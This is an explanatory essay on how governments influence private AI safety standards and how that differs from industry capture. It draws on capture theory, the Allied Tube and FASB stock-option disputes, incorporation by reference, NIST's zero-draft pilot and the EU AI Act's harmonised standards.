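# Public influence on private AI safety standards and how it differs from industry capture

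## Private standards, public authority and the meaning of capture

Private AI safety standards are the technical rules and safety frameworks that non-governmental committees and AI companies write for AI systems. Governments have considerable influence over them. Legislatures cite them in statutes, ministries commission them, officials sit on the committees that draft them, and an agency may press a company to change a policy it wrote for itself. Public influence is any act by which a public body shapes the content or force of a private standard. Capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because either can end with a public authority and a group of companies agreeing on a technical text.

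### What a standard is and who writes it

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, test, measure or describe something, so that different people do it the same way. US federal agencies use the definition in Circular A-119, an instruction from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), revised in 2016. It covers rules for products, production methods and management practices, along with test methods, terminology and labelling, but not codes of ethics or professional standards of personal conduct. Some standards state a required result, such as a maximum error rate, and leave the method to the manufacturer, while others prescribe the design. OMB wants agencies to prefer standards that state results where they can.

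The main international committee for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of two standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO dates the committee to 2017 and lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. ISO is non-governmental, and iTeh's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* puts ISO's membership at more than 170 countries. Public bodies and civil society groups also take part in SC 42 through liaison status, which is held by the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. BSI, the British standards body, describes its own AI work as moving through proposal, drafting, public comment, resolution of the comments and approval before publication. The European Union relies on two regional bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

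AI companies also write standards for themselves. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may publish a safety framework that describes how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. A company drafting its own framework does not have to meet the requirements that a standards committee must meet to count as a voluntary consensus body under Circular A-119. The committee must open its work to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, follow published procedures, hear appeals, and reach general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after a fair hearing of objections.

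Governments use private standards mainly to save money and draw on private expertise. OMB gives both reasons and adds that common standards help trade and competition. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-only ones unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. Agencies have considerable discretion because "impractical" covers any standard that would serve their needs poorly.

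Under the circular, standards that fix terms, units or methods of measurement ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective judgements. A vocabulary for machine learning would therefore ordinarily need less scrutiny than a rule on how often a fraud-detection system may wrongly accuse people. The rule requires somebody to decide how many false accusations are tolerable, and skill in software gives no one special authority to decide that.

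### How a private standard acquires public force

A private standard binds nobody until something attaches a legal consequence to it. That happens in four ways.

The most direct way to make a private standard binding is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation cites the standard. The private owner often keeps the copyright and sells copies, so people may have to pay to read a rule they must obey. OMB therefore asks agencies to consider whether the owner will offer free read-only access while the public comments on a proposed regulation, what copies cost, and whether a lay reader could understand a summary. Public officials decide which privately written standards become law and which edition applies. If the standards committee later publishes a stricter edition whose costs outweigh its benefits, the agency may keep the old one.

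A presumption of conformity is a gentler mechanism. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a harmonised standard, a European standard that gives detail to an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to have a product that meets the law's corresponding requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, this presumption is available for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. A company may take another path, but it must then make the case for compliance itself, so the standard is hard to refuse in practice even though it is formally voluntary.

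A legislature can also make a company's own safety framework legally binding, as several American states have done. Such a law need not set any limit on risk. It requires a frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, so that breaking a promise in the framework breaks the law. But the company still decides what to promise. Unless the statute sets a minimum or restricts amendments, a developer can avoid a breach by weakening an inconvenient promise first.

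In the remaining case, no public body acts at all. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) describes how this happens. A law requires an AI system to be accurate, fair or open to human oversight, but leaves the detail to later standards or guidance, which do not arrive. The provider must still show that it complies, so it writes down its own interpretation of the requirement and certifies its system against that. When somebody later complains of harm, a court or regulator needs a standard to judge the system by and finds the provider's documentation. According to Just Security, providers are already working this way under the AI Act because the European committees missed their deadlines.

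American employment law has a similar gap. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups. Federal guidelines from 1978 specify how to compare pass rates, what gap counts as a problem, and what kind of study shows that a test predicts job performance. Agencies wrote those guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests. Neither Congress nor the responsible agency has produced an equivalent for machine-learning tools, and Just Security finds that the companies that run these tools are writing their own documents instead.

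The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for its last step, in which courts treat a provider's paperwork as the measure of the law. Just Security cites no judgment where this happened and concedes that the paperwork may not survive review. Its most serious example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The case shows what can happen when no outside benchmark exists to force a correction, but it involves a public agency, and there is no sign that the agency's documents became the legal test.

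Whether this default amounts to capture depends on why the public detail never came. Just Security points to underfunded standards bodies, a shortage of people who know both engineering and law, and companies on the drafting committees that have reason to keep specifications loose. Of these, only companies deliberately keeping specifications loose would be capture. Poor funding and scarce expertise are failures of the institutions themselves, even if companies benefit from them.

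### Capture, from Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that regulation serves the regulated. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article made this idea famous but never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

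Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive of these, because newcomers would claim a share. By Stigler's figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have left American oil refiners as well off as import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices, but a subsidy would have drawn in more refiners. Applied to safety standards, the theory predicts that large companies will welcome strict, expensive rules that small ones cannot afford.

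His worked example concerns trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and the railways wanted low limits wherever trucks competed with them. Stigler fitted this equation to the states:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (percentage of highways with a good surface)

Limits were higher where farmers had more trucks, where rail hauls were long enough for trucks to pose little threat, and where roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits railway influence, but it does not show that any railway asked for the limits. Stigler included road quality because the public would worry about damage to the highways, so the equation includes a public interest as well as private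 ones. The direct evidence comes from Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks serving a single railway station but only 7,000 pounds for trucks running between stations, where they competed with trains.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to inferences of this kind. Stigler had advised researchers to deduce a law's intended effects from its actual ones. But almost any rule benefits someone, so researchers who look for winners will almost always find them. Carpenter and Moss credit the economist Roger Noll with spotting this danger of circularity. They find the same weakness in a much-quoted 1892 letter, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railway president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come round to the railways' view. The letter is good evidence of Olney's expectations, but it doesn't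 show what the commission did.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a shift in regulation, in law or in application, "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated companies, caused by "the intent and action of the industry itself". Unlike Stigler's thesis, this definition requires both harm to the public interest and industry action that causes it. A rule that benefits companies while protecting the public is therefore not capture, and neither is a gain that companies get by coincidence, through official error or as a by-product of good regulation. Carpenter and Moss accept that intent is hard to prove and that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

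They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime. Under weak capture, industry influence has made regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off with it, so the sensible response is to repair it. For example, a standards committee may still be well worth having even if companies have weakened one of its twenty tests.

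What people want from AI law depends partly on how much capture they expect and how strong they expect it to be. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites Stigler to argue against new technology-specific statutes. He expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, so he would rely on general law, such as tort and contract, and let courts adapt it case by case. Carpenter and Moss had warned against moving so quickly from the risk of capture to less regulation. Just Security's argument raises another problem for Dickinson's remedy. If a judge must apply a general legal duty to a complex AI system and no public specification exists, the judge may have little to work from except what the company wrote.

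The Carpenter and Moss definition also has gaps. They ask anyone alleging capture to defend some account of the public interest, but do not choose between the settled will of democratic majorities and a calculation of economic welfare as its measure. They focus on industry, but allow that a trade union or activist group could also capture a rule. The definition does not cover a ministry that weakens a private safety rule for its own convenience, with no outside interest behind it, however much harm it does.

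### What experts report about capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), is the main study of capture in AI policy. To identify capture, they look for a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it, but do not make intent a separate condition. They used earlier research to list 15 mechanisms of influence, from lobbying and campaign donations to the friendships and shared backgrounds that make an official receptive. They then asked experts, in 17 interviews, which mattered most in AI. The table gives the counts for eight of the mechanisms.

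| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem, the priorities or the measures of success | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies and trade associations put their case directly to policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold, select or distort what officials learn | 9 |
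| Status | Policymakers defer to people of high technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or news outlets | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians and their staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall an official process | 1 |

Of the 15 mechanisms, "private regulator capture" and agenda-setting are the most relevant to private standards. Private regulator capture is influence over auditors and standards bodies, whose work regulators then adopt. Companies have the money and staff to attend many committees, and some interviewees feared that this over-representation would bias the standards. One suggested that certain companies might be deliberately slowing AI standards bodies. Agenda-setting happens earlier, before a committee or legislature has begun work. Companies publish their own frameworks and metrics,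 such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which lawmakers can use as a starting point. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful and that self-regulation can be useful.

Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed using regulation to shut out competitors, and one of those thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. These views differ from the account in Stigler and Dickinson, where heavy regulation protects incumbents from competition.

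The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly for convenience, from government, research and civil society, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of mechanisms before asking which were most relevant. The count of 15 out of 17 therefore measures how many informed outsiders found agenda-setting important when prompted, not how often companies set the agenda or whether any policy changed as a result.

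Interviews are still a reasonable tool because much of the conduct leaves no public record. They can reveal unexpected channels of influence, and separate accounts can corroborate one another. For example, two experts independently mentioned a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act. Documents can support part of the account. By one count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. But heavy lobbying does not by itself amount to capture, and Wei and colleagues report that most of their interviewees did not regard American AI policy as captured. The experts also had no shared standard for judging this. When asked what AI regulation should achieve in the public interest, they named 14 different goals.

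### Why the direction of influence does not settle the matter

The state can influence the private bodies that write standards. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the European Commission for more transparency in how private committees develop AI standards, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Companies can also influence the state, as when an engineer explains to a regulator that a proposed test would miss the fault it is meant to find. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable for this reason.

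Knowing whether pressure comes from the state or from companies is not enough to judge whether it serves the public. A ministry may press a company to loosen a limit that protects the public because the ministry wants to use the product without it. A company may ask for a law that holds it and its rivals to a higher level of safety. An industry may also draft a plan and persuade officials to adopt it, and an observer who saw only the resulting government policy would mistake it for public influence.

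The Carpenter and Moss definition helps with the circle, because it makes the observer look for the industry's part in the result. It does not ask whether the public body had the power to intervene in the first place, or whether anyone can challenge what it did. An intervention can fail on either ground without a trace of capture. Five questions cover both kinds of failure:

- **Authority:** what legal authority did the public body have?
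- **Origin:** who asked for the change?
- **Process:** how open was the process?
- **Content:** did protection for the public rise or fall?
- **Remedy:** who can contest the result?

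## American precedents: private committees, Congress and standards copied into law

Two American disputes over private standards are old enough to have clear outcomes. In 1980 steel companies packed a meeting of a standards body to keep a competing plastic product out of the electrical code, and one of them later lost in the Supreme Court. In 1994 the US Senate pressed another standards body to drop an accounting rule, and the companies that had fought the rule avoided it for a decade. The steel companies acted alone, while the companies in the second dispute benefited from public influence on a private standard.

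### The packed meeting in Allied Tube v. Indian Head

The National Electrical Code sets requirements for wiring in American buildings. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private organisation, publishes the code and revises it every three years. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law, but it affects the market even where they do not. At the time of the dispute, many insurers would not cover buildings that did not comply with the code, and many inspectors and contractors would not use products that it left out.

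Steel was the established material for conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Indian Head made conduit from PVC, a plastic, and proposed that the 1981 code allow it. An expert panel at NFPA agreed. The proposal then went to the association's 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it.

Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, arranged with other steel interests to pack the NFPA meeting with supporters. According to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*, the group recruited 230 people to join NFPA and paid more than $100,000 to get them to the meeting. The recruits included sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. Organisers told them where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The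 meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head appealed to NFPA's board of directors, which found that the steel group had got round the rules without breaking them, and let the result stand.

Indian Head then sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The jury found that Allied had broken no NFPA rule but had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It set damages at $3.8 million, which the statute triples. Allied invoked the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning the government, even if they aim to harm a competitor. It argued that lobbying NFPA was much like lobbying a legislature because so many governments copied the code into law.

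The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two in June 1988. LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* states that a party with an economic interest has no such immunity when it conspires to influence a private standards body and the competitive harm flows directly from that private action. Justice Brennan's majority opinion pointed out that no government had given NFPA official authority and that the people voting answered to no electorate. Some of them also stood to gain from keeping a competitor out. Although rounding up supporters is ordinary in an election, companies were not entitled to do it when setting a standard for their own market.

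The holding was narrow. The jury had awarded damages only for sales that Indian Head lost because of the code's influence in the market, not for sales lost because governments enacted it. Allied would have kept its immunity if it had asked city councils to ban plastic conduit. An industry can therefore face an antitrust suit for capturing a private committee, but is usually safe from one if it persuades a legislature to pressure the committee.

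The remedy also depended on an injured competitor, Indian Head, which had lost sales and could afford to sue. If every developer on an AI committee wanted a weaker test for dangerous capabilities and benefited equally from it, there might be no excluded rival to bring the case. People whom the weaker test put at greater risk would have trouble showing harm to competition, which is the kind of injury antitrust law recognises.

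### Congress and the accounting of stock options

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, has the legal power to set accounting rules for listed companies. It leaves most of this work to a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), and treats the board's standards as authoritative. The SEC and Congress can each overrule the board, so its independence depends partly on their restraint.

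The dispute concerned employee stock options. An option is a right to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed today. Under a rule that FASB's predecessor issued in 1972, a company generally measured the cost of an option on the day of the grant like this:

cost = market price of the share − price the employee will pay, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose a company grants an employee an option to buy a share at $50 when the share trades at $50. Under the old rule, the company would report no expense. But the option has value, because the share may rise and the employee need not buy if it falls. The Black-Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing options, gives a value of about $19 if the option lasts six years, the share's volatility is 30% a year, the interest rate is 4% and there are no dividends. If the company granted a million such options and had to count their estimated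 value, it would report an expense of about $19 million, spread over the years in which employees earned the options.

In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies disclose that value in the notes to their accounts for three years and then deduct it from earnings. More than 500 letters had arrived before the proposal came out, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. Technology companies, which relied heavily on options, led the opposition. They organised letter-writing campaigns and a rally in Silicon Valley in March 1994. One memo for the rally described the board's members as "7 FASB Bureaucrats" threatening employees' stock plans. The six largest accounting firms also objected.

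In 1993, Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut introduced a bill to overturn FASB's approach to stock options. A memo on the bill, *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling* (McCormick, 1993), quotes him as conceding that the approach "may be defensible" as "abstract accounting theory". He objected that it would harm job creation and competitiveness. In November he asked the SEC to stop the project. His office's press release, *Senator Lieberman Calls For SEC Action On Stock Options* (1993), called FASB's process a sham and cited a letter to the SEC from ten national associations.

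On 3 May 1994 the Senate passed his amendment, which expressed the view that FASB should keep the existing treatment of options. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98* records a vote of 88 to 9, with every Republican who voted and most Democrats in favour. The amendment had no legal force. The same day, the Senate voted 94 to 2, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*, for an amendment by Senator Carl Levin declaring that Congress should not impair the board's objectivity "by legislating accounting rules". Most senators therefore supported both a specific accounting rule and the board's freedom to set its own.

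Lieberman (1994), *Amendment No. 1668*, argued on both accounting and economic grounds. The accounting argument was that options are hard to value when employees cannot sell them and may forfeit them if they leave, so estimates might make company accounts less comparable. The economic argument was that small companies short of cash use options to attract staff, and would offer fewer if each grant cut their reported profits.

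FASB could assess the accounting arguments, but its chairman, Dennis Beresford, declined to weigh the economic ones. In a letter to Levin ten days after the vote, Beresford (1994) said that the board had "neither the mandate nor the competence" to judge whether the predicted effects would occur, nor the authority to decide whether they would be good or bad. Its task was to provide neutral information. He argued that leaving the cost of options out of a company's earnings would not make the cost disappear and would deny investors a fact they needed. He pointed to the savings and loan industry, where regulators had altered accounting rules for policy reasons and, in his view, done more harm than good.

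The board held out for another seven months. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, had supported the board but then advised it not to endanger its own future. In December 1994 the board voted five to two to give up mandatory expensing, according to Wood LLP's *FASB Harsh Option Cost Rule Reversed*. Board members acknowledged yielding to political pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1994). The final standard, issued in October 1995, required companies to disclose the estimated cost of options in a note and encouraged them to deduct it from earnings, which few did. FASB wrote in the standard that the dispute had threatened the future of private accounting standard-setting.

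This was public influence if judged by who applied the final pressure. Elected senators voted in the open, and the head of a federal agency gave advice on a subject within its jurisdiction. But the demand had started with the companies that would have had to report the expense. The industry's part is easy to document, which satisfies half of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The other half, a shift away from the public interest, is harder to establish. Lieberman's amendment listed among the rule's opponents the Council of Institutional Investors and the United Shareholders Association, which represented the readers of company accounts. But Lieberman had conceded that the board might be right about the accounting, and the board retreated without being persuaded that it was wrong. The stronger reading is that industry used public authority to obtain a less informative standard, even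 though many senators may have sincerely believed it would protect jobs.

Later testimony supports that reading. In *Arthur Levitt Takes on the Street*, an interview with Financial Planning, Levitt called his advice to the board his "single biggest mistake" at the SEC. Jeffrey Skilling had been chief executive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He told a Senate hearing in 2002 that the intervention had let companies like his inflate reported profits. His claim deserves caution, because he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame and the business magazine CFO took his remark from a statement by senators who wanted the expensing rule. After 1995, careful investors could also find the cost of options in the notes to companies' accounts.

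Until 2002, FASB depended on sales of its publications and on voluntary contributions, many of them from the companies and accounting firms that its rules affected. That year, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company that disliked a proposed rule could no longer threaten to stop giving.

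The board then tried again to require the expensing of options, and its opponents again tried to stop it. CFO reported that one bill would have barred the SEC from recognising any new FASB rule on options during a three-year study. In July 2004 the House voted by 312 to 111 to limit expensing to the options of a company's top five executives until a study of the economic impact was complete. The bill stalled in the Senate, and Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) identified Richard Shelby, the chairman of the Banking Committee, as a powerful opponent of it. Shelby had co-sponsored Lieberman's amendment ten years earlier. In December 2004 FASB issued the rule, which required companies to deduct the estimated value of options from their earnings.

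Secure funding probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the House still voted to block the rule. The SEC Historical Society also credits the SEC's steady support, the change of mood after the frauds, and companies that had begun to expense options voluntarily to make their accounts more credible. FASB was also working with its international counterpart on a similar standard. A compulsory levy would make it harder for members of an AI standards body to cut off its funding, but the body would still need a regulator or legislature willing to defend it.

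### Rules for officials and rules for committees

An earlier version of Circular A-119, printed in the Federal Register (1998), directed agencies to prefer private standards and to join the bodies that write them, so that government could use the results. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 made this existing policy law. The act directs agencies to take part in standards bodies when doing so serves the public interest and fits their mission and budget.

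The 2016 version of OMB Circular A-119 sets rules for federal officials who sit on private standards committees. They join on an equal footing with the other members and may argue, vote and serve as chair if the committee selects them. The agency should send no more people than it needs for effective representation, and its staff should avoid undue influence or the appearance of it. Their participation does not commit the agency to the finished standard. Under these rules, an official may argue in committee for a stricter test, but an agency that filled a third of the seats with its own staff would be misusing the process.

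These rules would have done little to protect FASB, because they apply to agency staff who take part in a committee's process, and the Senate and Levitt pressed the board from outside. A member of Congress can threaten a standards body with legislation without joining a committee, submitting a comment or answering other members' technical objections.

The committees have rules too. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit that accredits American standards bodies and approves standards as American National Standards. Its *Essential Requirements* resemble the conditions that Circular A-119 sets for a voluntary consensus body, but go into more detail. Four requirements bear most directly on capture:

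- **Openness.** Anyone whom a standard would directly and materially affect may take part. The body may not make voting conditional on membership of an organisation or set fees that amount to an unreasonable barrier.
- **Balance.** The body should seek a mix of interests, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. For safety standards, the usual benchmark is that no single category should hold more than a third of the votes.
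- **Consensus.** Agreement has to go beyond a simple majority, and the body must try to resolve objections as well as hear them.
- **Appeal.** Someone with a procedural complaint must have a fair way to bring it, first to the standards body and then, if necessary, to ANSI.

Two items on this list conflicted at the NFPA meeting, where openness undermined balance. Anyone could join and vote, so the side that bought the most memberships won. Capping any one interest's votes would have made this tactic less effective, and requiring more than a simple majority would have made a four-vote margin less decisive. An appeal helps only if the people hearing it can consider more than whether someone broke a written rule, which NFPA's board did not do.

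Balance is harder to measure for AI than for conduit. A bank that buys a model is a user, but it may also adapt the model and sell the result. A cloud company may develop its own models, distribute a competitor's and use both. Such companies could fill seats in several categories without breaking the one-third benchmark. Because the benchmark counts votes and not resources, it treats a consumer group with one volunteer the same as a developer with a full-time standards team. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this difference in staff and money.

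### How a private text becomes law, and who may read it

Incorporation by reference is the point at which a committee's text starts to bind people who never took part in writing it. For a federal regulation it works as follows:

1. An agency chooses a private standard and a particular edition, and cites both in a proposed regulation.
2. The agency summarises the standard in its public notice and says how people can obtain a copy. The public comments on the proposal.
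3. The agency prepares the final regulation and sends a copy of the standard to the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal rules. The office's director must approve the reference. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the material has to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects.
4. The agency publishes the regulation. In law, the standard now counts as if the Federal Register had printed every page of it.
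5. If the committee later revises its standard, the regulation continues to refer to the old edition until the agency changes the reference.

The last step is a check on the committee. If references to a standard updated automatically, a private committee could change the law at its next meeting, which would conflict with the constitutional limits on private rule-makers. But the check also delays updates, so a regulation that cited a 2026 method for testing AI agents might still require it in 2030, long after developers had learned to pass the test without making the agents safer.

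The third step has produced most of the litigation. A "reasonably available" standard has never had to be free. An agency may cite one that costs hundreds of dollars, and the public can inspect a copy in person in Washington. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal texts online, posted hundreds of incorporated standards without permission. Three standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement: ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products; NFPA; and ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers.

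In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org*, decided in September 2023, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the non-profit, holding that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use, an exception to copyright. The trial court had reviewed 217 standards and found fair use for 184 of them and part of another. The rest raised problems such as differences between the posted text and the text the government had incorporated.

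Courts weigh four factors in deciding fair use. The first is the purpose of the copying. Public.Resource.Org was giving people free access to the law, whereas the standards bodies had written the texts to set good technical practice. The second is the nature of the work, and the court reasoned that a standard with the force of law is close to the facts and rules that copyright does not protect. The third is the amount copied. Public.Resource.Org had copied the standards in full, but the full text was binding. The court had much difficulty only with the fourth, the effect on the market. Free copies might reduce sales, but the standards bodies had not produced convincing evidence of losses after years of free posting. They also sold newer editions that the government had not incorporated into law, and offered free reading access themselves.

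The D.C. Circuit did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, came closer to that in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), which put model building codes in the public domain once a town enacted them. In 2024, Europe's highest court relied instead on the right of access to EU documents. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would help people read an AI testing standard that a federal regulation made binding, but it might not cover one that companies follow voluntarily.

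Standards bodies have a serious argument for charging for copies, because sales pay for staff, meetings and technical editing. If an AI standards body lost that income and turned to large developers for donations, the public could read its rules for free, but the industry would gain more control over them. FASB's compulsory fee avoids this trade-off, but Congress had to pass a statute to create it.

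### NIST's zero drafts

NIST can influence private AI standards before a committee begins work. Under a pilot project announced in March 2025, the agency writes a "zero draft", a nearly complete text for a proposed standard, and gives it to a private committee to develop. NIST does not regulate AI companies and cannot make anyone follow the result. It wants to speed up the writing of AI standards and draw on a wider range of expertise, two goals that tend to conflict.

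NIST says it first proposes topics and asks the public which to pursue and how to define them. For each topic it chooses, it publishes an outline or concept paper, collects comments, writes a draft, and revises that draft after more comments. Organisations can also hold listening sessions and invite NIST. The agency then submits the text to a standards body through the usual channels. This process lets people who would never pay to travel to an international committee influence the wording by email.

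NIST initially offered four topics and picked two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation of AI systems. It set aside measures against the risks of AI-generated content, and a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems and the parties involved in building them.

The documentation text is further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), published for NIST in July, is the first full draft. It contains a template for datasets and another for models, with advice on producing the documents and a way to adapt the templates to particular uses. In the draft, "shall" marks what an organisation must do before it can claim to conform, but it creates no legal duty, and nobody has to make the claim. The templates could still help small organisations that have no documentation process of their own, as ANSI's *NIST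 Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) mentions.

When the draft is final, NIST will send it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international AI subcommittee. INCITS/AI may then propose it as a new SC 42 project. If SC 42 accepts, its members can rewrite the text through the usual consensus procedure. NIST expects to contribute heavily but, in Amironesei and Dunietz's words, to be "just one voice among many".

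That is formally true and fits Circular A-119's rule that officials take part as equals, but it probably understates the advantage of writing the first version. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of industry influence, and a public agency can use the same channel. Committee members will debate the fields in NIST's template before they consider whether a template is the right approach. NIST is also already active in the subcommittee. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) lists contributions to more than a dozen SC 42 projects, including editing a data format for AI incident reports.

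Under the 1995 act, text that began in a government office could return to government with the authority of a private consensus. If SC 42 turns a zero draft into a published consensus standard, federal agencies would have a general duty to prefer it to a standard of their own. The committee's freedom to change or reject the draft is the main protection against this process becoming a formality. Any agency that wanted to make the standard binding on the public would still have to go through rulemaking, with its own notice and comment.

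It is too early to tell whether companies or anyone else will get most of what they want from the project, but this will be easier to investigate than it was for FASB because submissions become part of the public record. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised the process in its comments on the testing outline and asked for industry-led standards. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted the documentation standard to cover whole AI systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The July draft covers only datasets and models, so it leaves out components such as a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers before they reach the user.

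Amironesei and Dunietz explain the narrower scope by saying that documentation of whole systems is less mature and that they could find no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others. They invited reviewers to suggest one. Their explanation is plausible and shows no sign of pressure from industry. But the narrower scope also leaves companies with less to document, and a reader of a conforming document could learn a good deal about a model but little about the safeguards around it.

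NIST is not entirely neutral either. It describes its approach to international standards as "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary", and one of its stated aims is American dominance in AI. Amironesei and Dunietz say that industry in particular told the agency that common documentation would save time and effort. An agency with that mission may be well placed to write a useful template but less inclined to propose a demanding one. If consumer groups and foreign members of SC 42 want stricter requirements, they will have to press for them.

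NIST took comments on the documentation draft until 16 September 2026 and said the next revision might be the final one. At the end of July, the testing standard was still an outline, more than ten months after the comment deadline set by NIST (2025). A task group in the reorganised NIST AI Consortium, which includes outside organisations, is to work on it. The consortium planned to resume work in earnest in August. Neither text had gone to INCITS/AI by the end of July.

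## The European standards for high-risk AI

For the EU's AI Act, the European Commission orders standards from CEN and CENELEC, lets their experts write them, and then decides whether the finished texts will have legal effect. This is nearly the opposite of NIST's approach, which is to write a first draft and hand it to a private committee. Companies supply many of the experts at CEN and CENELEC, so critics see a risk of industry capture. But the Commission can intervene before, during and after the drafting, and it has rejected one text that large technology companies reportedly wanted.

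### From general requirement to presumption of conformity

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI systems in fields such as critical infrastructure, education, employment and the courts. Articles 9 to 15 require providers to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for complying with the act. Most providers may assess their own systems against these requirements.

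Article 9 of the AI Act requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but the act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, repeats this criticism from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. EU product law has relied on harmonised standards for technical detail since 1985. Earlier standards covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, so a threshold in a technical test could determine how much discrimination is allowed under the law.

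A standard passes through several stages, and public bodies have some power at each of them:

| Stage | Who acts | What a public body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | European Parliament and Council | Write more detail into the act, or amend it |
| Request | Commission | Choose the topics, deadline and conditions |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Send officials as observers, or join a national committee |
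| Public enquiry and vote | National standards bodies | Submit comments through the national body |
| Assessment | Commission | Refuse to cite the standard |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Commission | Give the standard its presumption of conformity |
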